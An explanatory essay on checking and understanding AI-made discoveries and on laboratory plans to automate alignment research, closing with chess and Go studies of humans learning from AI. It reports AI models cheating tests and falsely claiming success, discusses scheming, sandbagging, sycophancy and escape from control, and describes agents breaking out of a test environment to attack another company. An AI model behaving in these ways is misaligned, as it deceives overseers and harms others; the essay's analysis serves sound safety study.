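# Whether AI can help people discover new knowledge, and what that means for automating alignment research

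## Finding, checking and understanding a result

AI systems now carry out much of the work of scientific research. They suggest hypotheses, write and run the code for experiments, and have helped solve open mathematical problems, including some posed by Paul Erdős. Some AI laboratories plan to use such systems for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and how to tell whether they do. For that plan to work, somebody has to establish that each result is correct, and for many purposes people also need to know why.

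### Factoring 8,051

Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 can try dividing it by the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). On the twenty-third division, they find that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Checking this takes one multiplication, which works equally well whether the factors came from a person, a computer or a lucky guess. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the search becomes enormous, but the check is still a single multiplication.

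The number 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so it equals 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always factors, as a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), so 8,051 is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A person can find these factors by search and check them by multiplication without knowing why they work. A person who does know why can factor 9,991 in their head (it is 100² − 3², so 97 × 103) and knows that the trick is quick only when the two factors are close together.

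An AI system that designs a new drug in an afternoon does not reduce the number of patients or the time needed to show that the drug is safe. If the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has roughly a one-in-four chance of finding even a single case. For a 95 percent chance, the trial would need about 30,000 people. Some harms also take years to appear.

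Understanding a result can come after checking it, or never. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and still prescribe lithium that way. The paper calls a finding "verified" once someone has checked it by methods the field accepts, and "understood" once people in the field can also explain, defend and contest it. Below, checking means establishing that a result is correct, by proof, experiment, test or review, and understanding means knowing why it holds well enough to explain it and use it elsewhere.

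### Correct but unexplained

Mathematics has the strongest checks of any field, but even these don't guarantee understanding. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. After a proof passes, the formal statement might still not match the theorem people had in mind, or the checking program might be flawed. Both risks are small compared with the usual risk of a mistake somewhere in a long proof. But a reader can agree with every line of such a proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true.

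Mathematicians met a milder form of this problem in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer checked more cases than any person could, and mathematicians argued over whether the result counted as a proof or only as a certificate that the theorem was true. They came to accept it partly because, as Heidari and Mohseni note, people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof may come with no strategy that anyone understands.

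In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives a current example of this gap. An online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the argument, and several submitters have said they aren't qualified to. Tao follows a result through five stages: someone solves the problem, verifies the solution, and explains it clearly; other mathematicians digest it; and eventually it enters the textbooks in a better form than its first proof. He would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer had verified the proof.

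Good prose doesn't guarantee understanding either. Human authors tend to leave traces of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and Tao argues that readers learn from those traces where to slow down. A very polished AI-written proof can make the hard step look as easy as the routine ones. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes a related "illusion of understanding" in conversations with AI, where coherent text makes researchers feel they grasp more than the evidence warrants. A researcher's own sense of having understood is therefore weak evidence. Better tests are whether they can explain the result without the AI, say where it would fail, or apply it to a new problem.

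If an AI-designed treatment works in trials, patients should not have to wait until someone can explain why. Heidari and Mohseni agree that people should use it, label it as not yet understood, and keep working on the explanation. They want that explanation mostly in case something goes wrong, since people who don't know why a thing works are badly placed to predict or repair its failures. This matters least for a theorem checked in Lean, which stays true whether or not anyone follows the argument. It matters much more when the check is a few dozen tests, because an explanation gives people a reason to expect the same result in situations that nobody tested.

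### What alignment researchers do

Much alignment research consists of experiments on models, which are trained AI systems such as the one behind a chatbot. Researchers put a model in a situation that might lead it to misbehave, count how often it does, then change the training and count again. Other researchers work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network and how that produces its behaviour. They might look for an internal signal that appears when a model states something it has represented as false. Others work on theory, studying, for example, the assumptions under which a given training method would produce an honest system.

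Finally, somebody has to judge whether a new system is safe enough to deploy. This judgement is an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely the system is to be safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), focuses on one part of this assessment, the probability that the system is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

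These kinds of work differ considerably in how easy they are to check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, where experiments can show an idea to be wrong, as in ordinary science, from conceptual alignment research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking hard about it. He is fairly optimistic about checking empirical research, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science, but less optimistic about checking conceptual research. A deployment decision draws on both, since it relies on experiments and on an argument about what they imply for a system more capable than the ones tested.

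### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In a November 2024 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Jan Leike introduced a more general way to sort research tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues build on. A crisp task, such as proving a stated theorem, has clear criteria for success that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post about how to measure AI abilities, distinguishes tasks that are fuzzy because the goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but hard to check.

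People can do many fuzzy tasks reliably. They recognise pictures of buses, for example, though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture one of a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. In alignment, a likely example is deciding how much a test on a weak model shows about a stronger one. A laboratory could reduce random errors by hiring more reviewers and going with the majority, but if the reviewers all err in the same direction, adding more mostly increases confidence in the wrong answer.

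Tasks that look crisp can also have fuzzy parts. For example, an AI agent (a model that has tools and works towards a goal over many steps) may be asked to attack another model to expose bad behaviour. The agent's report will contain a crisp-looking count of successful attacks, but as Bowkis and colleagues observe, someone had to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

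Alignment researchers depend heavily on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the properties they care about. For example, they might use a model's score on a set of honesty questions as a proxy for its honesty. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually measure roughly what they want to improve. But alignment researchers can't give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study its behaviour in tests, signals from inside the network, or weaker models, and infer how it would act.

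Any proxy can mislead once someone optimises for it. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for two models from the first half of 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme setting, and these rates don't indicate how often models do this in everyday work, but they show why high scores need to be checked.

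One common safeguard is a held-out test, which checks whether a method works beyond the data it was tuned on by using test data its developers haven't seen. For example, a team might develop an honesty-training method on history questions, then have colleagues score it on medical questions the team never saw. This can show that a method works only on the history questions, but it won't reveal a flaw that both sets share. If the graders know the answer to every question, neither set measures whether the model is honest when nobody could catch it lying.

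Scalable oversight is a more ambitious remedy. It uses methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, often with help from other AI. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue over whether a long piece of research is sound, and a human judge has to settle only the one step that decides the argument. It is still unclear how well such methods work on the tasks where they are most needed. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that his group had spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks but had made little progress.

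### Questions to ask of an AI discovery

When an AI system has contributed to a result, it makes sense to ask who found it, how people checked it, and what they came to understand. It can be hard to say who found it, because a person may have chosen the problem, built the tools around the model, or picked one success out of many failures. Tao complains that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of human help. The kind of check matters as much as whether there was one, and an expert's opinion of an idea on paper is a fairly weak check. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites work by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas lost more of their apparent merit than human ideas did once people carried them out.

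AI agents may produce results faster than people can check them. In most sciences, checking was already behind before agents arrived. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites a large 2015 project that replicated only 36 percent of the psychology studies it repeated, and a later survey of about 1,500 scientists in which more than 70 percent said they had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. The article also estimates that the gap between scientific output and the ability to verify it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. This estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from the length of the tasks agents can complete rather than the number of findings they produce, and it assumes that human capacity to verify stays constant.

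Survey evidence is more modest. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists report saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41 percent of the 637 scientists in the survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. Among those who save time, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking what the AI produced. For someone with the average saving, a quarter is about an hour and three quarters, which still leaves a clear gain. (The scientists came from online panels, so keen AI users may be overrepresented.) Laboratory work therefore seems a more likely bottleneck for these scientists than checking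 AI output. It is hard to speed up because, as Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains, cells need time to grow even in an automated laboratory.

AI can also do some of the checking, and already does in mathematics with the help of languages like Lean. In other fields, a checker has to know unwritten conventions, such as which significance threshold a field uses or which data transformations it permits. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) argues that a checker that doesn't know these conventions will miss errors that violate them. AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the AIs whose research they review.

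Much of the optimism about automating alignment research rests on the belief that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the counterexample of a handwritten signature, which takes its owner a second to produce but is much harder for anyone else to authenticate. Leike still claims that judging is easier than doing in academic research, including alignment research. This is convincing for a new training method, which another team can rerun and score on a held-out test. It is much less convincing for a safety assessment, because nobody can safely test one by deploying the system and waiting to see whether the assessment was right.

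## The proposal that AI should do alignment research

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, suggested in *Alignment MVP* that people might not have to solve the alignment problem themselves. He wrote that people can currently solve only a small fraction of all problems, which may not include finding a complete solution to alignment. He proposed the more modest goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. He called this a minimal viable product (MVP), the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful.

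An AI system that does alignment research would not have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster than they do and try many ideas at once. It would not have to be perfectly aligned either. Leike noted that it could work without access to the open internet, and that it would still be worth having if it withheld some of its knowledge but sometimes offered useful ideas.

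### OpenAI's Superalignment team

That August, OpenAI made the idea part of its official approach in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The approach starts from training on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This stops working when people can't tell which answers are good, so OpenAI also wanted to train models to help with the rating. In one early experiment, people who read a model's criticisms of its own summaries found 50 percent more flaws on average. Under this plan, models would eventually do the alignment research and people would mostly review it.

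The same document lists ways the approach could fail. An AI assistant with a slight bias might amplify that bias in everything it helped to evaluate. More seriously, the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it is properly aligned. In that case, researchers would have to solve alignment before AI could help them with it.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a vast amount of compute (processing power). To check whether it could trust this researcher, the team planned to search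 automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far, spread over the four years.

The team lasted ten months. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, just after Sutskever and Leike left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it never received anything close to the promised compute, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The pledge was also vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. The team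 did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But its closure is poor evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, because the team never got the resources to try.

### What the laboratories plan now

When the team closed, OpenAI's leaders said the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* likewise recommends small steps and continuous testing over working backwards from an imagined end state. In autumn 2025, OpenAI revived the idea of an automated researcher, with a broader scope. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki set a target of March 2028 for a system that can run whole research projects on its own, with a "research intern" as an intermediate step.

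OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this future system as working under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment, and faster AI progress is one of the plan's purposes. This is a considerable change from 2022, when Leike proposed a system for alignment research. He thought one of the main drawbacks was that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than it sped up alignment, but he accepted the risk because he expected AI research to become automated anyway.

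OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human input. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an essay in which Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also writes that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences. These two positions are hard to combine unless the defensive work is done first.

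Leike now works at Anthropic, and a 2025 post on its alignment blog describes a more cautious routine. Developers audit a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind training as far as necessary and try again. If the same failures keep coming back, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks intractable. This could produce a system good enough to serve as an MVP without a full theory of alignment, provided the audits catch the failures that matter. Anthropic has also begun to experiment with automated alignment researchers (AARs), its name for AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments.

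### Why each generation might align the next

The case for all these plans starts from a shortage of people. In 2022 Leike's team had many more promising projects than researchers to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation turn money into alignment research by buying compute. The speedup depends on how much work people still have to do. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10 percent at their old pace, research can go at most ten times faster. At 99 percent, the limit is a hundred times. Reviewing counts as human work here, so the plans depend on people judging research much faster than they could produce it. Leike thinks they can, and in 2022 he wondered what the best of a million AI-generated alignment ideas would look like.

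The last step is to repeat the process. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that aligning the next model was substantially easier. If each model helps to align a slightly more capable one, people may never have to solve the harder problem without AI help. But the chain can also pass on mistakes. If each step had a 95 percent chance of preserving alignment and nobody ever repaired a failure, all ten steps in a ten-step chain would succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Later models might improve those odds by finding and fixing earlier errors, or they might inherit a flaw and hide it.

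Success so far may not show much about the later steps. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike saying that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since models aren't really superhuman yet. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* compares the laboratories to rocket builders who have no material that can withstand burning fuel but take comfort in having moved from maple to oak. The comparison assumes that today's methods are as hopeless for aligning superintelligence as wood is for building a rocket engine, which is what the two sides disagree about.

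### Carlsmith's analysis

Carlsmith's 2025 essay is the most thorough examination of the plan. He sets a higher bar than Leike did. He wants AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building this should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that people might be able to do it even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence unaided. He wants it soon because AI may greatly speed up the development of more capable AI, and human safety researchers, who are few and slow by comparison, would then run out of time.

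Much of the essay is about how people could trust the research. They can judge the output or the process that produced it. To decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can work through the physics or look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few suspects could invent a story that good. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, scientists reading a colleague's paper usually assume the colleague was trying to get it right, and they have less reason to assume this about an AI.

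Even an AI with no hidden plan might produce research that flatters the reviewers' existing views (sycophancy), or cheat on whatever test they use. Sometimes reviewers won't know how to judge a result. Scalable oversight should help them, but Carlsmith doubts it can solve the whole problem. He finds it hard to believe that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating the details for them. Experts reviewing expert-level AI research would be in a better position than those workers.

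To judge the process, researchers can study how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, researchers can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about how it will behave on level 3. They can also look at the model's internal workings or read the reasoning it writes down. Written reasoning has become weaker evidence since Carlsmith wrote. Kahn reports Pachocki as saying that advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

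Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first because people can check it more reliably, not because he thinks it takes less insight than theory. He counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. People have no such checks for philosophy or forecasts about the distant future, and experts in those fields go on disagreeing. Most alignment experiments resemble normal science, and researchers can also run them at computer speed and look inside the systems they are studying. Overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe are closer to philosophy.

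Automated experiments could then show which ways of checking conceptual work are reliable. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the model's help. They could have AI systems forecast events from after their training cutoff. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. An oversight method that did well on all of these would deserve more trust when researchers used it to check arguments about safety.

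Success in these experiments would still leave uncertainty about using AI for alignment research, because in each experiment somebody knows the answer or will soon find out. A model that has learned to give true answers and one that has learned to give answers experts find convincing could score equally well on physics problems at levels 1 and 2, and differ only at level 3. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first expert-level alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. But he accepts that using this system would require an argument that it is safe, and that the argument would be partly conceptual.

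Scheming would make automating alignment research harder. A review process that catches honest mistakes may miss sabotage by an AI that knows how the reviewers work. A scheming AI might also deliberately do worse research than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, or try to escape human control. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and hoped that the first systems able to do alignment research wouldn't be either. If they were, people might detect the scheming and train it away. As a last resort, people could try to get useful work out of a scheming AI while checking all of it very strictly. He finds this frightening and thinks anyone heading towards it should first look for another plan.

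The remaining failures on Carlsmith's list are practical. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. Companies might not do the tedious engineering that automation requires, or might give the finished system too little compute or time. Carlsmith says he has no clever answer to these problems. He thinks slowing the development of more capable AI would remain extremely important even if the automation worked.

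### Cotton-Barratt's three types of work

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, divides the field differently. One of its categories, empirical research, covers designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for. Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up the automation of this work, because AI agents that can automate research on AI capabilities will have nearly all the skills it requires.

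Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research, although alignment researchers now usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. This makes the easily automated part of the work smaller than Carlsmith's account might suggest. For example, a benchmark meant to measure honesty may instead measure how well a model remembers facts. It would still give consistent scores, and a thousand agents could spend months improving them without necessarily making the model more honest. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to make experiments easy to run before it can judge well what to measure, so he wants people to work on better measures now.

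Automating conceptual research is harder because there is no reliable signal of progress to train on. He suggests collecting examples of good conceptual work, finding ways to learn more from existing research, building software that gets better thinking out of models, and creating benchmarks for conceptual skill. But someone would have to decide what counts as good work on those benchmarks, so human judgement would still be the limiting factor.

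The third type is direct alignment work, which makes a particular system more aligned rather than adding to general knowledge about alignment. Cotton-Barratt compares it to engineering. An AI could inspect training data for problems, monitor another model during training, or provide the feedback that model learns from. To automate more of this work, developers would need setups in which AI can do these jobs, and models with good judgement about them. At the extreme, a model that already cared about being aligned would examine each change to itself and help choose the changes that made it more aligned. The danger is that developers could be wrong about whether the model cared about this at the start, and would then have put a subtly misaligned model in charge of its own training.

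### Judging work that one could not do

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued in several posts that people who don't know how to do alignment research can't safely outsource it to AI, because they won't be able to tell good work from bad. His objection applies to Leike's million ideas. Suppose one idea in a thousand is sound, and a reviewer accepts every sound idea and only 1 percent of the unsound ones. The reviewer will accept 1,000 sound ideas and 9,990 unsound ones, so only about one in eleven accepted ideas will be sound. If developers also train the AI to win the reviewer's approval, the unsound ideas will become more convincing and that proportion will fall.

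Leike replies in *Alignment MVP* that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, good proposals from human researchers won't get adopted either. This is a fair point against relying on humans alone, but the two cases aren't quite equal, because human researchers can usually explain how they reached an idea, and nobody has trained them on millions of examples of what reviewers like.

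Defenders of the plan can also point to mathematics and physics, where recognising a good result is far easier than finding one. But those fields have precise definitions and established tests, while alignment researchers have no agreed definition of, say, an honest system. If an AI reviewer points out a flaw in a safety argument, a person can often confirm it, but they have no similar way to confirm a report that there are no flaws. Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest against automated conceptual research.

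### Feedback from the world

A related worry is that AI will automate capabilities research before it automates alignment research. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that this might happen because nobody can safely try out alignment techniques on a superintelligence, and because alignment may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, while people have to judge alignment for themselves and may be wrong. The commenter added that a company can recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but may not recover from a failure of alignment.

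Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed, and thought it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. His essay offers some comfort, since sycophancy and cheating on tests also spoil capabilities research, and companies will spend heavily to fix them. Some of those fixes should help alignment researchers. But a company can often find out whether a product works by selling it and waiting, without learning how to judge difficult research in advance. The objection makes it more likely that alignment research done by AI will arrive late, which strengthens the case for slowing down capabilities, but it doesn't show that AI can't do the research.

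### Who gets the AI labour

Even if the plan is technically sound, a company has to choose to carry it out. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* observes that AI companies already employ many human researchers, most of whom work on capabilities. If it made sense to give most of the AI labour to alignment, it would presumably make sense to assign most of the human researchers to it too.

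One possible answer is that alignment has lacked suitable people, as Leike said in 2022, and that AI would remove the shortage. But by Kahn's account, the Superalignment team was short of chips, and replacing people with AI agents takes more chips. The best defence that *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* can offer for the plan is that if one company holds back, another will build superintelligence with worse methods. For a company that believes this, competition is a reason to work on alignment, but also a reason not to let that work slow it down.

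OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 gives some evidence on both sides. After its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute assigned to Astra in reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent within a week. The company therefore accepted delays for the sake of safety, but it reports that increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the drop in Astra's compute. OpenAI did not publish the share of its compute or agent labour that goes to alignment research, which would do the most to settle the question.

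## Chess ideas taught by AlphaZero to grandmasters

People who can't judge an AI system's work might be able to learn enough from the system to judge it later. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this in chess, where machines have been ahead of people for decades. They searched inside AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program, for ideas that human players don't use, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

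AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network estimates who is winning in a position and which moves are promising. A search then uses those estimates to explore continuations and pick the best one. Players have long used chess programs to check particular moves, but this only answers questions a person thinks to ask. The researchers wanted to find ideas without knowing beforehand what they were.

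### Finding a concept in the network

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layers the team searched. The list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the study treats a concept as a direction in that space. The further a position lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers have found many familiar concepts in neural networks this way, but the method misses any idea that a network stores in a more complicated form.

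To find a direction, the team compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. Write z⁺(t) for the network's numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) for its numbers after t moves of a rejected one. The team looked for a vector v such that, at every step t,

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t).

The concept must be at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, it must be no more present in the chosen line than in the rejected one. Among the vectors that met these conditions, the team chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most entries to zero and removes irrelevant information. They focused on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in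 training.

The team then checked whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

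The team then checked whether each remaining concept was new to people. They tried to rebuild the concept's vector from patterns in the network's response to grandmasters' games, and again from patterns in its response to AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters. A concept that passes is rare in recorded human play, but some player may still have thought of it.

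### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king.

A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count this is a bad trade, since a queen is worth 9 points and the two pieces together are worth 6. When players sacrifice a queen, it is usually for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White goes on developing pieces. White has the better game, but would be losing if Black's pawn were not on h6.

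In a second puzzle that the team assigned to the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of the white king. Schut and colleagues say it is not clear exactly what the two plans have in common. Their best description is that both exploit the opponent's weaknesses to improve White's position over the long term. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

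### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first worked on four puzzles per concept unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles had no labels or explanations, so the players had to work out the ideas from examples.

All four grandmasters improved, with scores rising from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent after, though one player accounts for nearly half of the gain. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study did not measure whether the players later won more games.

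The study describes no control group, so the players may have improved because the later puzzles happened to be easier, or because they had learned that the answers tended to be strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think elite players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual moves. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did, to show how much the concepts themselves helped. Recruiting that group would have been difficult because there are very few world champions.

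Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. With results this uneven, the usual calculation across concepts gives at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The authors call the experiment a proof of concept. It is reasonable evidence that these players could apply some of AlphaZero's ideas in new positions, but it gives little information about how large the benefit is or how long it lasts.

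### Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides much more data. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed within about a year. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by comparing it with the best move that KataGo, another superhuman program, could find. For example, if KataGo's move gave a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's move gave 52 percent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

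The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. The researchers also identified the point in each game where the sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in the database. After 2016, this point came earlier, and new moves went from being about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones to about 0.1 points worse, even though familiar moves had improved too.

Memorising the programs' moves may explain some of this improvement, but not all of it. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement among the 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Play also improved after move 20, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players seem to have learned something general, although the data don't establish whether they could explain what they learned.

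Measuring play with KataGo makes the result slightly circular, because players who study with similar programs will tend to play more like KataGo. But these programs beat every human player, so playing more like them is probably a real improvement. Showing that the programs caused the improvement is harder. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how computers changed elite play, describes the best evidence, which is a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

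*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on the same question with 1,155 people. Participants chose routes through a network to collect points, and the best strategy was to accept early losses in order to reach much larger rewards. In 15 all-human groups, only one of 600 participants discovered this. Another 15 groups began with three machine players that had learned the strategy, and each new generation could watch players from the one before. In nine of these groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, after the machines had gone. About 30 to 50 percent of people in each generation also described it in writing, which is better evidence of understanding than a good score. But the researchers had designed the task so that the winning strategy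 was easy to learn once someone had seen it, and many discoveries can't be explained in one sentence.

### From games to science

Chess suits this kind of teaching because winning settles whether an idea works, much as a computer can check whether a proof is correct. The rules are also complete, so AlphaZero could learn about chess itself rather than about imperfect measurements. Centuries of recorded games and a reliable rating system let researchers estimate what people already know and how well they play.

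Models trained on scientific data may predict it well without learning how the world works. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, describe a model that predicted planets' paths accurately but had not learned Newton's mechanics. Researchers looking inside protein models have had more success, but the concepts they recovered, such as the sites where other molecules bind, were already well known. Posner and colleagues also cite evidence that models of gene activity in single cells learn which genes tend to be active together, but not which genes control which.

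Such a model can still contain something useful. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports that a compact algorithm for blood-cell development, extracted from one of these single-cell models, is competitive with existing methods. But an algorithm can do this job well without revealing what causes cells to develop as they do.

An example from January 2026 comes closer to new human knowledge. The interpretability company Goodfire studied a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to chemical marks on DNA, but Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* found that the model relied mainly on fragment length. The researchers then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Given one person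 with Alzheimer's and one without, it would score the person with the disease higher about 78 percent of the time. A classifier based on the chemical marks would do so 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

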